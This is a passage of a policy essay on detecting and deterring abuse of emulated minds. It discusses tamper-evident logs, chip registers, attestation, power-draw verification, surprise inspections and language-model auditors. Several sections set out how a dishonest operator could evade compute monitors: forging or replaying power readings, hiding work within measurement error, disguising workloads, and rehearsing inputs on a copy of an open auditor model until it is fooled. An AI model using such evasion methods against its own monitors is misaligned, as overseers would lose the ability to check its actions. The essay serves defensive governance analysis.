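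The simplest remedy is for an independent office to keep signed records of the emulation's subjective time. Once every subjective hour, or every six minutes by the clock, Mara would send the office her counter reading. The office would sign it with the time and keep a copy, much as a certificate log returns a signed timestamp to anyone who submits a certificate. If the office received a reading of 1,001 hours at 09:06 and again at 13:06, with higher readings in between, it would know that somebody had rolled her back. The office has to keep the copies because a rollback would erase any that Mara stored in her own memory.

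Mara's host could block her messages during the torment and claim that it had paused her. The office could then compare the gap in her messages with the log and the electricity bill. In the variant, where the host torments a copy while Mara works, time receipts would not help, because Mara would still send hers on time and the host would block the copy's. A careful host could combine the two methods by tormenting Mara while a calm copy of her sent the receipts.

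| Remedy | What it could prove | Storage for Mara's 40 hours | Main risk to her | How a host might defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded state with a depositary | What she experienced | At least 1.3 petabytes | A thief could run her | Deposit a different state and log a false hash |
| Distress markers | When she may have been in pain, and for how long | About 1.2 megabytes | Others could monitor her feelings | Falsify or miscalibrate the readings |
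| Time receipts | That she lived hours she cannot remember | A few kilobytes | Very little | Block her messages, or send them from a copy |

Legislators should require time receipts for every emulation, because the receipts cost almost nothing and reveal only a clock reading. Depositing states after long rollbacks is worth the expense because nothing else preserves the victim's own account. Legislators should hold off on distress markers until researchers have tested them on emulations who volunteer.

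### False entries

A tamper-evident log protects whatever the host wrote in it, including lies. If the host logs a pause at 09:00 but keeps running Mara, the Merkle tree will preserve the false entry. Witnesses would not notice, because they check only that the log is consistent. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that the operator is behaving correctly from checking that the entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often complete some of the checks and assume they have finished.

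Some lorry drivers have exploited the same weakness in the tachograph, a sealed device that records driving time and that European law requires in many lorries. They placed a magnet on the sensor that feeds it, so that the device recorded a rest break while the lorry was moving. The seal and the records remained intact, but the information was false before it was recorded. A host could similarly interfere with the program that counts Mara's hours.

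A false entry can still help a prosecutor, because the host signed it and can no longer change it. Suppose the log records a pause from 09:00 to 13:00, but electricity meter readings contradict it. If there were no log, the host could say it had been running tests on the emulated mind, but now it would also have to explain why it recorded a pause. The false entry may also prove that the host knew it was leaving no record of the rollback.

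Hosts could make each other's logs harder to falsify afterwards. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines regularly exchange their latest hashes and record the ones they receive in their own logs. If Mara's host had exchanged hashes with a competitor at 11:00, it would need the competitor's help to rewrite its earlier entries. The host could still log something false in the first place, but it would have to do so before the exchange.

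Honest mistakes will also end up in the log. In 2025 the network company IPng retired part of a certificate log because a software fault had put incorrect data into its Merkle tree. A law on emulations should let hosts correct mistakes by adding a new entry that refers to the old one. Pharmacists in England already do this in their controlled drug registers, where they may not alter an entry and must correct mistakes in a dated note.

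### Who holds the keys and reads the log

A log would not deter anyone if nobody read it, and Mara cannot rely on what her host shows her. An independent monitor should therefore check every emulation's counters and alert that emulation's representative when a counter falls. Similar volunteer-run services monitor the Go Checksum Database and send an email when a new version of a program appears.

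The monitor does not need to know whose counter it is reading. Replacing names with ordinary hashes would give little protection, because anyone with a list of names could hash them all and look for matches. Valsorda protected email addresses from this attack with a verifiable random function, which works like a hash that only the holder of a private key can calculate but anyone can check. If an independent office held the key, it could tell Mara's representative which entries were Mara's without telling anyone else.

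Different readers also need access to different parts of the log. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the machine encrypts each entry with a key that depends partly on the type of entry. The trusted outside machine gives each reader keys only for the types they are allowed to see. An inspector could read every start, stop and restore, but would need a court order for distress markers or the reason for a medical rollback. The host should not hold the only copy of any of these keys, because destroying that copy would make the entries unreadable.

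Mara should be able to see her own entries and name someone outside who can see them too. She should not hold the only key to her discarded states, because the host could look for it in her files, or pressure her for it and then roll her back. Her representative could hold one of the three parts of the key instead.

### How long to keep the records

Crosby and Wallach noted in 2009 that more than 10,000 US regulations governed how organisations store and manage data. Some existing duties resemble what a host would need. English pharmacists must keep a controlled-drugs register for two years after its last entry. American securities brokers must keep many of their records for three or six years, either in a form nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail from which the original can be recreated. The brokers' rule is the closer model because it allows for the possibility that a firm has a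 reason to change its own records.

Even six years may be too short for an emulation, who might not learn of a crime against her for decades. Log entries are small enough to keep for much longer. At 2.6 gigabytes a year, a century of Mara's entries would take up about a five-thousandth of the space of one snapshot. The law could require keeping them for as long as anyone can prosecute the crimes they might reveal, which for torture may be forever.

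The log also has to remain available as evidence if the host closes. When operators retire certificate logs, outsiders sometimes struggle to copy them in time. After a complaint about this in June 2026, Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*, agreed to delay closing some of the company's old logs and to allow faster downloads. *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that a log that closed in January left a complete archive for anyone to download. A host should have to send a full encrypted copy of its log to an independent archive every day.

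The host should eventually delete some entries, such as distress markers from ordinary days, which have little use after a few months and could embarrass the emulation if they leaked. Crosby and Wallach's design allows the host to delete entries that meet an agreed rule while proving that it deleted nothing else. In one test on a log of four million entries, they kept only the entries from a single computer, which removed about 98 per cent of the entries and 95 per cent of the tree in 14 seconds. An auditor has to check the affected period before the deletion, because some proofs will no longer be possible afterwards.

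A retention period is hardest to set for discarded states. They are expensive to store, and a stolen one could lead to another crime, so a depositary would want to delete them quickly. But each is also a person who could be run again, and deleting the last copy may be a killing. A depositary should therefore keep a state until an independent reviewer has compared the host's explanation with the log, the receipts and the electricity records. If anything fails to match, the depositary should keep the state until a court has decided whether to examine or revive it. If everything matches, someone other than the host should still decide whether it is right to delete the state.

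## Finding emulations run outside the log

A log contains nothing about a machine that never reported to it. In the variant of Mara's case, the host could move the 09:00 snapshot to an unregistered computer and torment the second copy there. The log would still pass every test because nobody would have altered an entry.

Researchers who study possible AI treaties face a similar problem in working out whether a government or company could secretly train a powerful AI system. They have begun testing ways to check what data centres compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hidden work in known data centres from work in data centres that nobody has declared. A cheat will choose whichever is less likely to be caught, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. This research is about AI systems, and some of it is harder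 to apply to an emulated mind.

### What an emulation would run on

The more hardware a hidden run needs, the easier it is to find. Nobody knows how much an emulation would need, but Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for a human brain. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running a person at human speed would take four of these chips at the lowest estimate, about 3,200 at 10¹⁸ operations a second, and more than three quadrillion at the highest estimate, in which case nobody could run an emulation.

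Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. The announcement *the state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* names memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal brains. At the low estimate of 1.3 petabytes, Mara's state would fill the memory of 16,250 A100s with 80 gigabytes each.

A host could use fewer chips by keeping most of Mara's state on slower drives, but she would then run slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of a human-sized cerebellum that used 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer and ran 578 times slower than real time. At that speed, Mara's 40 hours would take more than two and a half years, which would give inspectors far longer to find her.

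Programmers can sometimes avoid the memory limit. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes a University of Sussex model of a monkey's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons, that ran on one desktop computer. The program regenerated the connections between neurons as needed instead of storing them. This works if a rule can produce the connections, but Mara's are particular to her, so her host would have to store them.

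### Registers of capable hardware

Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. Tracing chips that companies have already sold would be difficult.

Suppose a register lists a million chips and inspectors ask to see 300 of them. If a host has moved 16,250 chips to a secret site, the chance that at least one of the 300 is missing is 1 − (1 − 0.01625)³⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. If it has moved only four, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. A register would therefore work well if emulations need thousands of chips, but very badly if they need only a handful.

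Satellite images and suppliers' records might also reveal a large secret site. Baker and colleagues treat them only as supporting evidence, because a builder could disguise the site or put it underground.

### Attestation

Attestation lets an inspector check what software a machine is running without trusting its owner. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. With secure boot, the chip loads only approved system software when it starts. That software can use the key to sign a certificate that records which program ran on which data. The approved system software could stop a host from swapping in a program that runs emulations without logging them.

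Several chip makers already sell or plan chips with some of these features, and Baker and colleagues mention a limited, openly published system for signing certificates about AI models. A host could still run something without producing a certificate. Preventing that would require system software that certifies everything the chip does, which nobody has yet built.

The software would also have to recognise an emulation. A host might disguise Mara as a weather simulation by rearranging her data, and Baker and colleagues consider disguised data an unsolved problem even for AI models. A stricter chip would run only programs on an approved list, but this would heavily burden everyone who uses the same chips for other work.

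If emulations need many linked chips, a simpler safeguard is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a group with restricted outside connections cannot take part in a larger training run, whatever program the chips run. The same restriction could make ordinary computers unsuitable for emulations without anyone having to inspect what they run.

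Another proposal is a chip that slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new licence, so that stolen chips eventually become useless. This design would be dangerous on a machine that runs emulated people, because a lost message or a corrupt official could suspend all of them. Such a chip should save its occupants' states before stopping, and someone other than the host should be able to restart them.

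### Power readings

An inspector can also measure a chip's electricity use with equipment the host does not control. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. Their program used five-second recordings to distinguish AI training, use of a trained AI model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The chip also reports its own power use, but software under the host's control reads those figures, so a dishonest host could forge them or replay old ones.

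This method needs examples of the forbidden work, and none exist for emulations. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative on the same type of chip. He recorded the current during permitted work and trained a program to flag anything different. The program detected all 188 episodes in which AI training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

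The weakness is in the reference recordings. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 recordings of forbidden training to them, the program missed every instance of one kind of disguised training and raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector. A host that ran a hidden emulation while inspectors made their reference recordings might hide it from them in the same way.

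A hidden emulation might stand out on a machine that is supposed to be idle. But on a machine that legally runs emulations, the computing done by Mara's tormented copy might look much like that done by Mara at work, so the inspector would need to know how much computing took place as well as what kind.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computing a power meter would leave undetected. The energy used per operation varies with the number format and the data, so an inspector has to allow for the possibility that the declared work used a lot of energy. A host can do that work with less energy and use the difference for hidden computing.

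Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work needs between *a* and *A* units of energy per operation, and hidden work needs at least *c*. Energy limits hidden work to *h*(*A* − *a*)/*c* + *b*, as a share of capacity, where *b* allows for uncertainty about the power an idle machine draws. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time, which limits it to (1 − *h*)*g*, where *g* is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs. Hidden work therefore can't exceed the smaller of these two limits.

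On A100 chips, *A* was 2.19 picojoules, *a* was 1.10 and *c* was 0.51, which makes *b* about 0.26. The researchers took *g* as 2 because the chip runs 8-bit calculations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16, so a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's full capacity in the declared format. If the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers, as an emulation might, the figure would fall to 66 per cent. These are upper limits, but the researchers constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent. Under the strictest extra conditions they considered, the upper limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

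Metering a whole building would be cheaper than metering every chip, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of large training runs, which alternate between calculation and communication about once a second. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, but only in simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. Nobody knows whether an emulation would have a recognisable rhythm, and a legal one would presumably have the same rhythm as a hidden one.

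### An account of computing time

Inspectors can ask the host to account for its machines' time instead of identifying each program themselves. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The host has to show that too little unexplained time remains for a violation.

Suppose a site has 100 identical units of hardware, giving it 2,400 unit-hours a day. The log accounts for 2,250 of those hours and meters show that another 100 were idle, which leaves 50 unexplained. If the measurements are accurate to within 1 per cent of the site's capacity, the error is at most 24 unit-hours, so the host has to explain the gap. The cause might be innocent, such as a failed job that left no entry.

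A hidden run that used only 10 unit-hours would be within the error. If one unit runs one emulation at human speed, the host could conceal ten subjective hours of torment every day. Mara's 40 hours would use 40 unit-hours at any speed, so the host could hide them if it spread them over four days but not if it inflicted them in one morning. A host can hide more at a large site. With 1,000 units, a 1 per cent error would cover 240 subjective hours a day.

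Measuring for longer helps if the errors are random, because high and low readings partly cancel out. Over 30 days, a typical random error of 24 unit-hours a day grows to about 24 × √30, or 131 unit-hours, while the hidden run adds up to 300. But if a faulty meter is always wrong by 24 unit-hours a day in the same direction, the error grows to 720, which is still large enough to conceal the hidden run.

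The assumed 1 per cent error is also optimistic. Even the 5.9 per cent limit for power measurements would let about 142 unlogged unit-hours a day go undetected at this site.

A host could also exaggerate how much time its legal work takes. Scher and Thiergart point out that AI chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the task needs. A host could log an emulation as needing 24 unit-hours, run it efficiently in 20, and use the other four for a hidden copy, and the log would still account for all 24. To detect this, inspectors need to know how much computing the logged work requires.

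### Surprise checks

An inspector who arrives without warning can count the emulations running and compare the number with the log. If inspectors check a random share *q* of all periods, a host that abuses someone in *n* separate periods has a 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of being caught at least once.

| Share of periods checked | One episode | 20 episodes | 60 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 45% |
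| 5% | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Occasional checks are therefore likely to catch habitual abusers but not someone who commits abuse only once. For a 95 per cent chance of catching an isolated episode, inspectors would have to check 95 per cent of all periods, which is almost permanent monitoring.

A host can make abuse harder to detect by running the emulation faster. If each period lasts an hour, a four-hour ordeal at human speed covers four periods, and checking 5 per cent of periods gives a 19 per cent chance of catching it. At a thousand times human speed, the same ordeal takes about 14 seconds and will usually fall within a single period. The chance of catching it is then at most 5 per cent, because the inspector would have to check that period and look during those seconds.

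The formula also assumes that every check would detect the abuse and that the host cannot predict when a check will happen. If a check detects only 80 per cent of hidden runs, *q* falls from 5 to 4 per cent, and the chance of catching a host that abuses someone 60 times falls from 95 to 91 per cent. A host with a few minutes' warning could stop the run and delete it.

### Checking the work without running the mind

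Inspectors can test an operator's claims about ordinary software by repeating part of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running random segments of an AI system's training or use on a trusted machine to see whether the results roughly match. This takes electricity and time, and needs further tests to catch faked results.

Repeating part of an emulation's work means running a person, so it raises the same objection as re-running Mara's morning, that any suffering would happen again. Checking 5 per cent of the site's 2,250 logged hours would create 112.5 extra subjective hours of life a day, and each check would leave a new branch to keep running, store or delete. The 5.9 per cent limit on hidden computing has the same problem, because it holds only if the inspector can re-run the declared work.

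Alternatively, inspectors could recalculate a tiny part of the brain. They could choose 10,000 neurons at random, record the signals reaching them for one second, and check that a trusted machine calculates the same responses. These would be about a ten-millionth of Mara's neurons, and such a scattered group seems very unlikely to feel anything. The inspectors could use the time the calculation took to estimate how much computing the whole emulation needs and whether the host had exaggerated it. Nobody has tested this on an emulation, and connections between distant parts of the brain could make the estimate inaccurate.

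### Encrypted computation

Encryption can hide an emulation from inspectors and even from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record samples of the data passing between chips, but these help only if the data is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. Some chips keep a customer's program secret from the company renting out the chips, so the company might not know that a customer was tormenting an emulation on its hardware. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide in a digital world.

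Homomorphic encryption would go further by letting a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. One commenter on *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, who thought replaying stored states was harmless, admitted to "some real uncertainty" about a simulation run this way. Another thought throwing away the key would make no moral difference, since it would only hide part of reality from us, like sending a spaceship beyond the edge of the observable universe.

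The second commenter also suggested that an emulation might prefer to live in an encrypted environment, where outsiders could not manipulate it. That is a reason not to ban encrypted emulations altogether. Encryption could stop Mara's host from reading or editing her thoughts, though the host could still roll her back by restoring an older encrypted file.

Homomorphic encryption also requires much more computing. If it multiplied the work by 1,000, an emulation that needed four chips would need thousands, and one that already needed thousands would need millions. Encryption does not hide electricity use, and the electricity used by even thousands of chips would be hard to conceal, so inspectors could still use power readings and time accounts to look for unexplained computing.

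### Compromised chips

A host that extracts a chip's secret key can sign false certificates that look genuine. Baker and colleagues doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined owner. They cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

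Separate sensors are easier to protect because inspectors can choose the supplier, keep the design simple and take some of the devices apart. If an emulation needs thousands of chips, the host would have to compromise all of them, and the more employees this involves, the more likely one is to report it. If an emulation needs only four chips, one skilled engineer might be able to compromise them all.

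### Small private machines

Baker and colleagues designed their checks for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and suggest that users with small numbers of chips could be exempt from tracking. That exemption would be safe at first if emulations needed 16,250 chips. But chips and software improve, and Baker and colleagues expect any fixed limit on computing to become harder to enforce over time.

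If an emulation could run on a few chips, an exemption for small users would cover the machines an abuser would choose. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern any hardware that can run minds, including private computers. This could mean monitoring almost every home and office to find a few criminals.

It may be better to control snapshots than computers. Nobody can torment Mara on a private machine without a copy of her, which takes up more than a petabyte even at the low estimate. The law could require hosts to account for every snapshot and every transfer, and impose heavy penalties for possessing an unregistered snapshot. This would do little about copies that had already been stolen or brains scanned in secret.

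### Hosts abroad

Inspectors cannot examine a machine in a country that refuses to admit them, and the host could rent one there. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in cooperative states. If an emulation needs thousands of chips, these controls might leave few places to run one, and a foreign data centre that large would be hard to hide from satellites and intelligence agencies. Export controls would make little difference if an emulation needs only a few chips.

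The host would still have to get Mara's snapshot out of the country. Sending it would take more than a day even over a fast connection, and the network company would have a record of the traffic. The host could ship the drives instead, but that would create customs papers or require a smuggler, who might talk to investigators. A legislature could make it a crime to send a snapshot to any host that does not keep an equivalent log and admit inspectors. The prosecutor could then charge the person who sent Mara abroad, and would not have to prove what happened to her there.

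## Independent inspection of hosts

Officials may be able to tell from power readings and time accounts that a host is running an emulation it has not logged, but not whether she is suffering. To find out, someone has to inspect the contents of the machine, which include the private thoughts of everyone who lives on it.

### Why the state might open a private computer

Bostrom and Shulman want society to monitor any computer that can house minds, even in a private home, mainly because its owner could abuse someone there without anyone outside knowing. They also point out that a group of copies may earn its living from knowledge they all carry, so a thief who takes one copy can ruin the rest. If most people one day live and work inside computers, laws on wages and workplace safety will protect few of them unless those laws apply there too.

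Their model for dealing with abuse is child protection. A child protection agency can act without a complaint from the child, enter a home with a court's permission, and move the child somewhere safe. Mara would need all of this. An inspector who found her in pain and left her on the host's machine would achieve little, because the host could roll her back as soon as the inspector had gone.

But child protection agencies usually learn of abuse from reports, and do not routinely search homes without one. In the United States, about 70 per cent of these reports come from people who meet children through their work, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. Mara's colleagues might report a long absence, but in the variant nobody outside the host meets the tormented copy. An agency for emulations would therefore have to search machines without waiting for a report. Mara is also an adult,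 and an agency that treated her as a child might override her wishes about how to live.

### An inspector that forgets

A human inspector who has read Mara's thoughts cannot promise to forget them. Bostrom and Shulman therefore suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to the machine, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. In *Rules*, Hanson describes a similar inspection by a spur, his word for a copy made for a short task. A police spur, cut off from the outside world, could examine private data in detail. If it found nothing illegal, it would end, and outsiders would learn only that result.

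Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined an earlier version of the idea for treaties between countries that distrust each other. A team of emulated monitors, with members from every country in the treaty, would run inside an openly published program that protected them from tampering. They would regularly be reset to a saved state so that no country could use what they had learned. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code, and each member would have its own way to raise the alarm.

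A simple inspector of this kind already exists as a prototype, with a language model in place of a digital person. *Auditor in a Box* describes an openly available model that runs in a sealed part of a processor, where the machine's owner cannot read its memory. Both sides sign a plan that fixes what the model may examine and what it may report, which can be as little as a single yes or no. In one example, an AI company asks what share of a user's messages concern work and receives only the totals. The prototype is a demonstration, and anybody can sign in as either party. *LLM Secured Systems* compares using language models as privacy gatekeepers with Hanson's use of emulations, and warns that demanding uses will need robustly tested models.

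Limiting each report to yes or no protects privacy less well over many visits. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one person among a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and 256 answers could reveal a 32-byte encryption key. A dishonest agency that could choose its own questions could therefore learn almost anything. The law would have to fix the question in advance, so that a hundred visits would produce only a hundred answers about whether anyone was suffering serious abuse.

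### An inspection of Mara's host

Suppose inspectors arrive at 11:00, when the host has been tormenting Mara for 20 subjective hours.

Inspectors need legal authority to enter. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant if the occupier refuses them entry. But a judge can grant one for a whole area under reasonable standards, without evidence against that particular home. Some closely regulated businesses have less protection. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allowed inspections of vehicle junkyards without a warrant, though in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the court refused to treat hotels the same way. A legislature could try to classify commercial hosts as closely regulated businesses and require an area warrant for home computers. A warrant does more to restrict who may inspect than what they may see. In Bolts' *Everything,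 Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance*, a writer who has published a book on surveillance says that a judicial warrant can reach anything a person does digitally.

The officials then need access that the host cannot manipulate. If their digital inspector ran on the host's own machine, the host could roll it back and repeat the visit, showing it different files each time, until it reported nothing wrong. The digital inspector should instead run on a sealed device that the officials bring with them and that notifies an outside office each time it starts. The officials should also have the power to pause every emulation on arrival. A short pause does Mara no harm, and it stops the pain and any attempt to restore the 09:00 snapshot.

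During the examination, the inspector compares the paused states with the log and looks for signs of severe pain. Running at a thousand times human speed, it would have 100 subjective hours in six minutes. It would probably find Mara's ordeal if it inspected at 11:00, but at 14:00 it would find her calm and the machine in order. It also could not notice that her state exactly matched her state at an earlier visit, because it would have forgotten that visit. Each inspector should therefore leave hashes of what it examined with an independent office, for the next inspector to compare.

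A host might also stage a scene to deceive the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman suggest publishing the inspector's source code so that everyone can check how it works. But *Auditor in a Box* notes that someone with an identical copy of an open model can experiment on it in private until they find an input that fools it. Bostrom and Shulman see a similar danger for digital minds, since a weakness found in one copy can be used against all of them. If the inspector were an emulated person, the host would also be deceiving her over and over as it rehearsed. As one remedy, *Auditor in a Box* suggests approving several models and choosing one at random for each run. A host that had learned to fool one of ten inspectors would then fail nine times out of ten, unless the same trick worked on several of them.

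If the inspector reports no crime, nothing else should leave the device. If it reports a crime, the officials should move Mara to a safe host and seal the evidence, including the inspector's reasons, for a court. Otherwise, an inspector that reported a crime and then forgot everything would destroy evidence much as the host did.

The host can then appeal. *Auditor in a Box* would let it correct the data that caused a false alarm, or propose a second question whose answer would explain it, and the model would judge either one inside the sealed box. The host might show, for example, that the woman in apparent pain was acting. Bostrom and Shulman would permit this if the digital actor was content, but not if playing the part created an inner character who really suffered. *Auditor in a Box* assumes that anyone wrongly accused will have evidence to clear them. This is optimistic for emulations,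 because an innocent host may have no idea why part of Mara's brain looked distressed. Mara also needs a way to appeal, so her representative should be able to ask for a different inspector if the first one misses her abuse.

### Access Monitor Prevent

An inspector can look for pain only if somebody knows what pain looks like in the data. Under Access Monitor Prevent, a proposal for avoiding suffering in digital minds, people could create an advanced digital system only if they could tell what it was experiencing. They would then monitor the system and keep it out of any state that has the functional signs of suffering in humans.

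To qualify, a system must be "functionally connected" to a normally functioning human. This means that the laws of nature would allow someone to turn the human into the system gradually, part by part, without changing the organisation that determines behaviour. Nobody has to carry out the conversion. The claim that the two would then have similar experiences rests on an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers, known as "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks):

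1. A woman looks at a red apple while scientists replace her neurons, a few at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job.
2. Suppose that the fully silicon version of her would see green where she saw red. Somewhere in the series there must then be two neighbouring versions whose experiences differ markedly. The proposal lets neighbours differ by up to 10 per cent of the brain, so that they are close enough to count as the same person.
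3. Scientists could install both versions of the part that differs and switch between them, so that the apple kept turning from red to green and back.
4. The brain's organisation would be the same throughout, so she would go on saying that nothing had changed.
5. It is hard to believe that an alert and rational person could miss such a change. The silicon version's experiences are therefore probably similar to hers.

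Someone who thinks experience depends on living neurons can accept the fourth step and deny the fifth. What the woman says depends on how her brain is organised, so she would report no change whether or not her experience had changed. The argument makes it seem very strange that a healthy mind could be wrong about this, but does not prove it impossible. The proposal's conclusion is also conditional: if the digital system is conscious, its experiences are similar to the human's. That would help a prosecutor show that Mara's pain was like human pain, but would not answer a host who says that Mara feels nothing. Chalmers has a companion argument against that claim, in which experience fades as the chips go in while the person insists that it is as vivid as ever.

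The proposal's strictness limits its use. It would ban most kinds of advanced AI because their workings do not match a human brain's. It would even ban a human-like system whose builders had removed its capacity for pain, because the system would no longer match a normal human. Builders would also have to show that a system qualified before creating it, which nobody knows how to do. According to the proposal, worldwide adoption may be unrealistic, although local adoption could still prevent some suffering.

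The proposal suits brain emulation best, because an emulation copies the organisation of a human brain. But the rule depends on a builder who wants to comply. Mara's host could alter her copy so that the usual signs of pain disappeared, and the altered copy would no longer match a human brain closely enough for the argument to apply. A calm reading would then not show that the copy was free of pain, so inspectors would first have to check that the software and the brain model were the approved ones.

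Preventing all suffering would also be a poor rule for a free adult, who may want to grieve for a friend or finish a painful run. One option in the proposal is to allow limited suffering when the person benefits from it and has a life worth living. Inspectors could focus on severe pain that continues after the emulation has tried to stop it, which would cover Mara's 40 hours but not most everyday suffering. They would still need to know more about which brain states accompany severe pain in humans.

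### What existing inspections find and miss

Governments already inspect places where victims cannot easily complain. More than 90 states have joined the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, in force since 2006. It allows an international committee to visit prisons, police cells and other places of detention and to speak to detainees in private. It also requires each state to set up its own inspection body.

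In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley compared 16 countries over 30 years. Less torture was associated with independent monitoring, more strongly with prosecuting torturers, and most strongly with safeguards in the first hours of detention, such as access to a lawyer and a doctor. Bodies that handle complaints had no measurable effect. Countries that introduce monitoring may be improving in other ways too, so the study cannot establish exactly how much torture the visits prevented.

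Inspectors also cannot report on places they never enter. The international committee suspended a visit to Ukraine in 2016 after officials kept it out of places where it suspected the security service was holding people. It suspended another to Australia in 2022 because authorities in New South Wales and Queensland refused it entry to some sites.

American inspectors check laboratories under the Animal Welfare Act, usually once a year. The Act does not cover rats and mice bred for research, which are most of the mammals in laboratories. Even when inspectors find abuse, it may continue. From July 2021 they cited Envigo, a company that bred beagles in Virginia for laboratories, for dozens of violations, but it kept its dogs until the Justice Department went to court in May 2022. Animal charities then found homes for about 4,000 of them. Reviewers can also disagree about what is acceptable.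 Scott Plous and Harold Herzog (2001) took 150 proposals for animal experiments from committees at 50 American institutions and had a second committee review each one. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

Since 2018, slaughterhouses in England have had to film all areas that contain live animals, keep the footage for 90 days and show it to official vets on request. The cameras' effect is hard to measure. If recorded breaches fall, workers may be treating animals better or hurting them out of shot, and if breaches rise, the cameras may be revealing abuse that always went on. Someone also has to watch the footage, and eight cameras running for ten hours a day produce 80 hours of it. A vet who watches one hour sees little more than 1 per cent of that day's footage. In 2015 the government's Farm Animal Welfare Committee advised that cameras could support direct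 observation but not replace it.

| Regime | Main evidence | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to places of detention | Private interviews, records and the building itself | Poor conditions and abuse that detainees will describe | Secret sites, and detainees too frightened to talk |
| Laboratory-animal inspections | Records, and the animals' condition on the day | Bad housing, untreated illness and missing paperwork | Species outside the law, and rough handling between visits |
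| Slaughterhouse cameras | Continuous film | Incidents that nobody reported | Anything out of shot or on film that nobody watches |

Private interviews, the greatest strength of prison visits, would fail after a rollback because Mara would honestly say that nothing had happened. A laboratory-style examination would show her to be in perfect health. Continuous recording comes closest to what her case needs, and a program could check all of it instead of 1 per cent, though she would lose much of her privacy.

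### Privacy and property

Mara may object to inspections more strongly than her host does. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's developers also confine and monitor her to make sure she is safe, which the two philosophers argue can seriously wrong her. An inspector with full access could read Mara's thoughts about her friends or learn something she has never told anyone.

Making the inspector forget afterwards does not entirely answer this. If erasing Mara's memory of torture does not undo the torture, erasing the inspector's memory of Mara's thoughts does not undo the intrusion. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a capable AI might violate somebody's privacy just by working out her thoughts from her public behaviour. Erasing the inspector's memory can still prevent gossip, blackmail and embarrassment, which are most of what people fear from a search.

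American courts have considered inspections that reveal only a crime. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed police to lead a drug-sniffing dog around a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the sniff would reveal only something that nobody has a right to possess. Justice Souter objected that drug dogs make mistakes, so a false alarm can lead police to search an innocent person's car. Eight years later, in *Florida v. Jardines*, the court held that bringing such a dog to the front door of a house was a search. An inspector that reads minds is far more intrusive than a dog at the door, even if it reports only a single word.

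A reasonable compromise would be to let inspectors check subjective-time counters and signs of severe pain without Mara's permission, since a host could force her to refuse. They should read her thoughts only if they have a warrant or if she consents while running on machines other than the host's. Routine checks would then miss some psychological cruelty, such as threats that cause fear without much pain.

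Owning a machine does not give the host a right to keep a person where nobody can check on her. The host will object that the machine is its property and contains trade secrets, perhaps including a cheaper way to run emulations. An inspector that forgets what it saw protects those secrets better than a human factory inspector, who remembers. The host can fairly ask for compensation if a needless inspection interrupts its business.

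### State surveillance and captured inspectors

A state that can search every computer for torture can also search for dissent. *Auditor in a Box* points out that a program that reads conversations works the same way whether its instructions mention biological weapons or political affiliation, and the people it watches cannot see those instructions. Shulman suggests that a state that copied its officials might have one for every other resident, and could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian regime.

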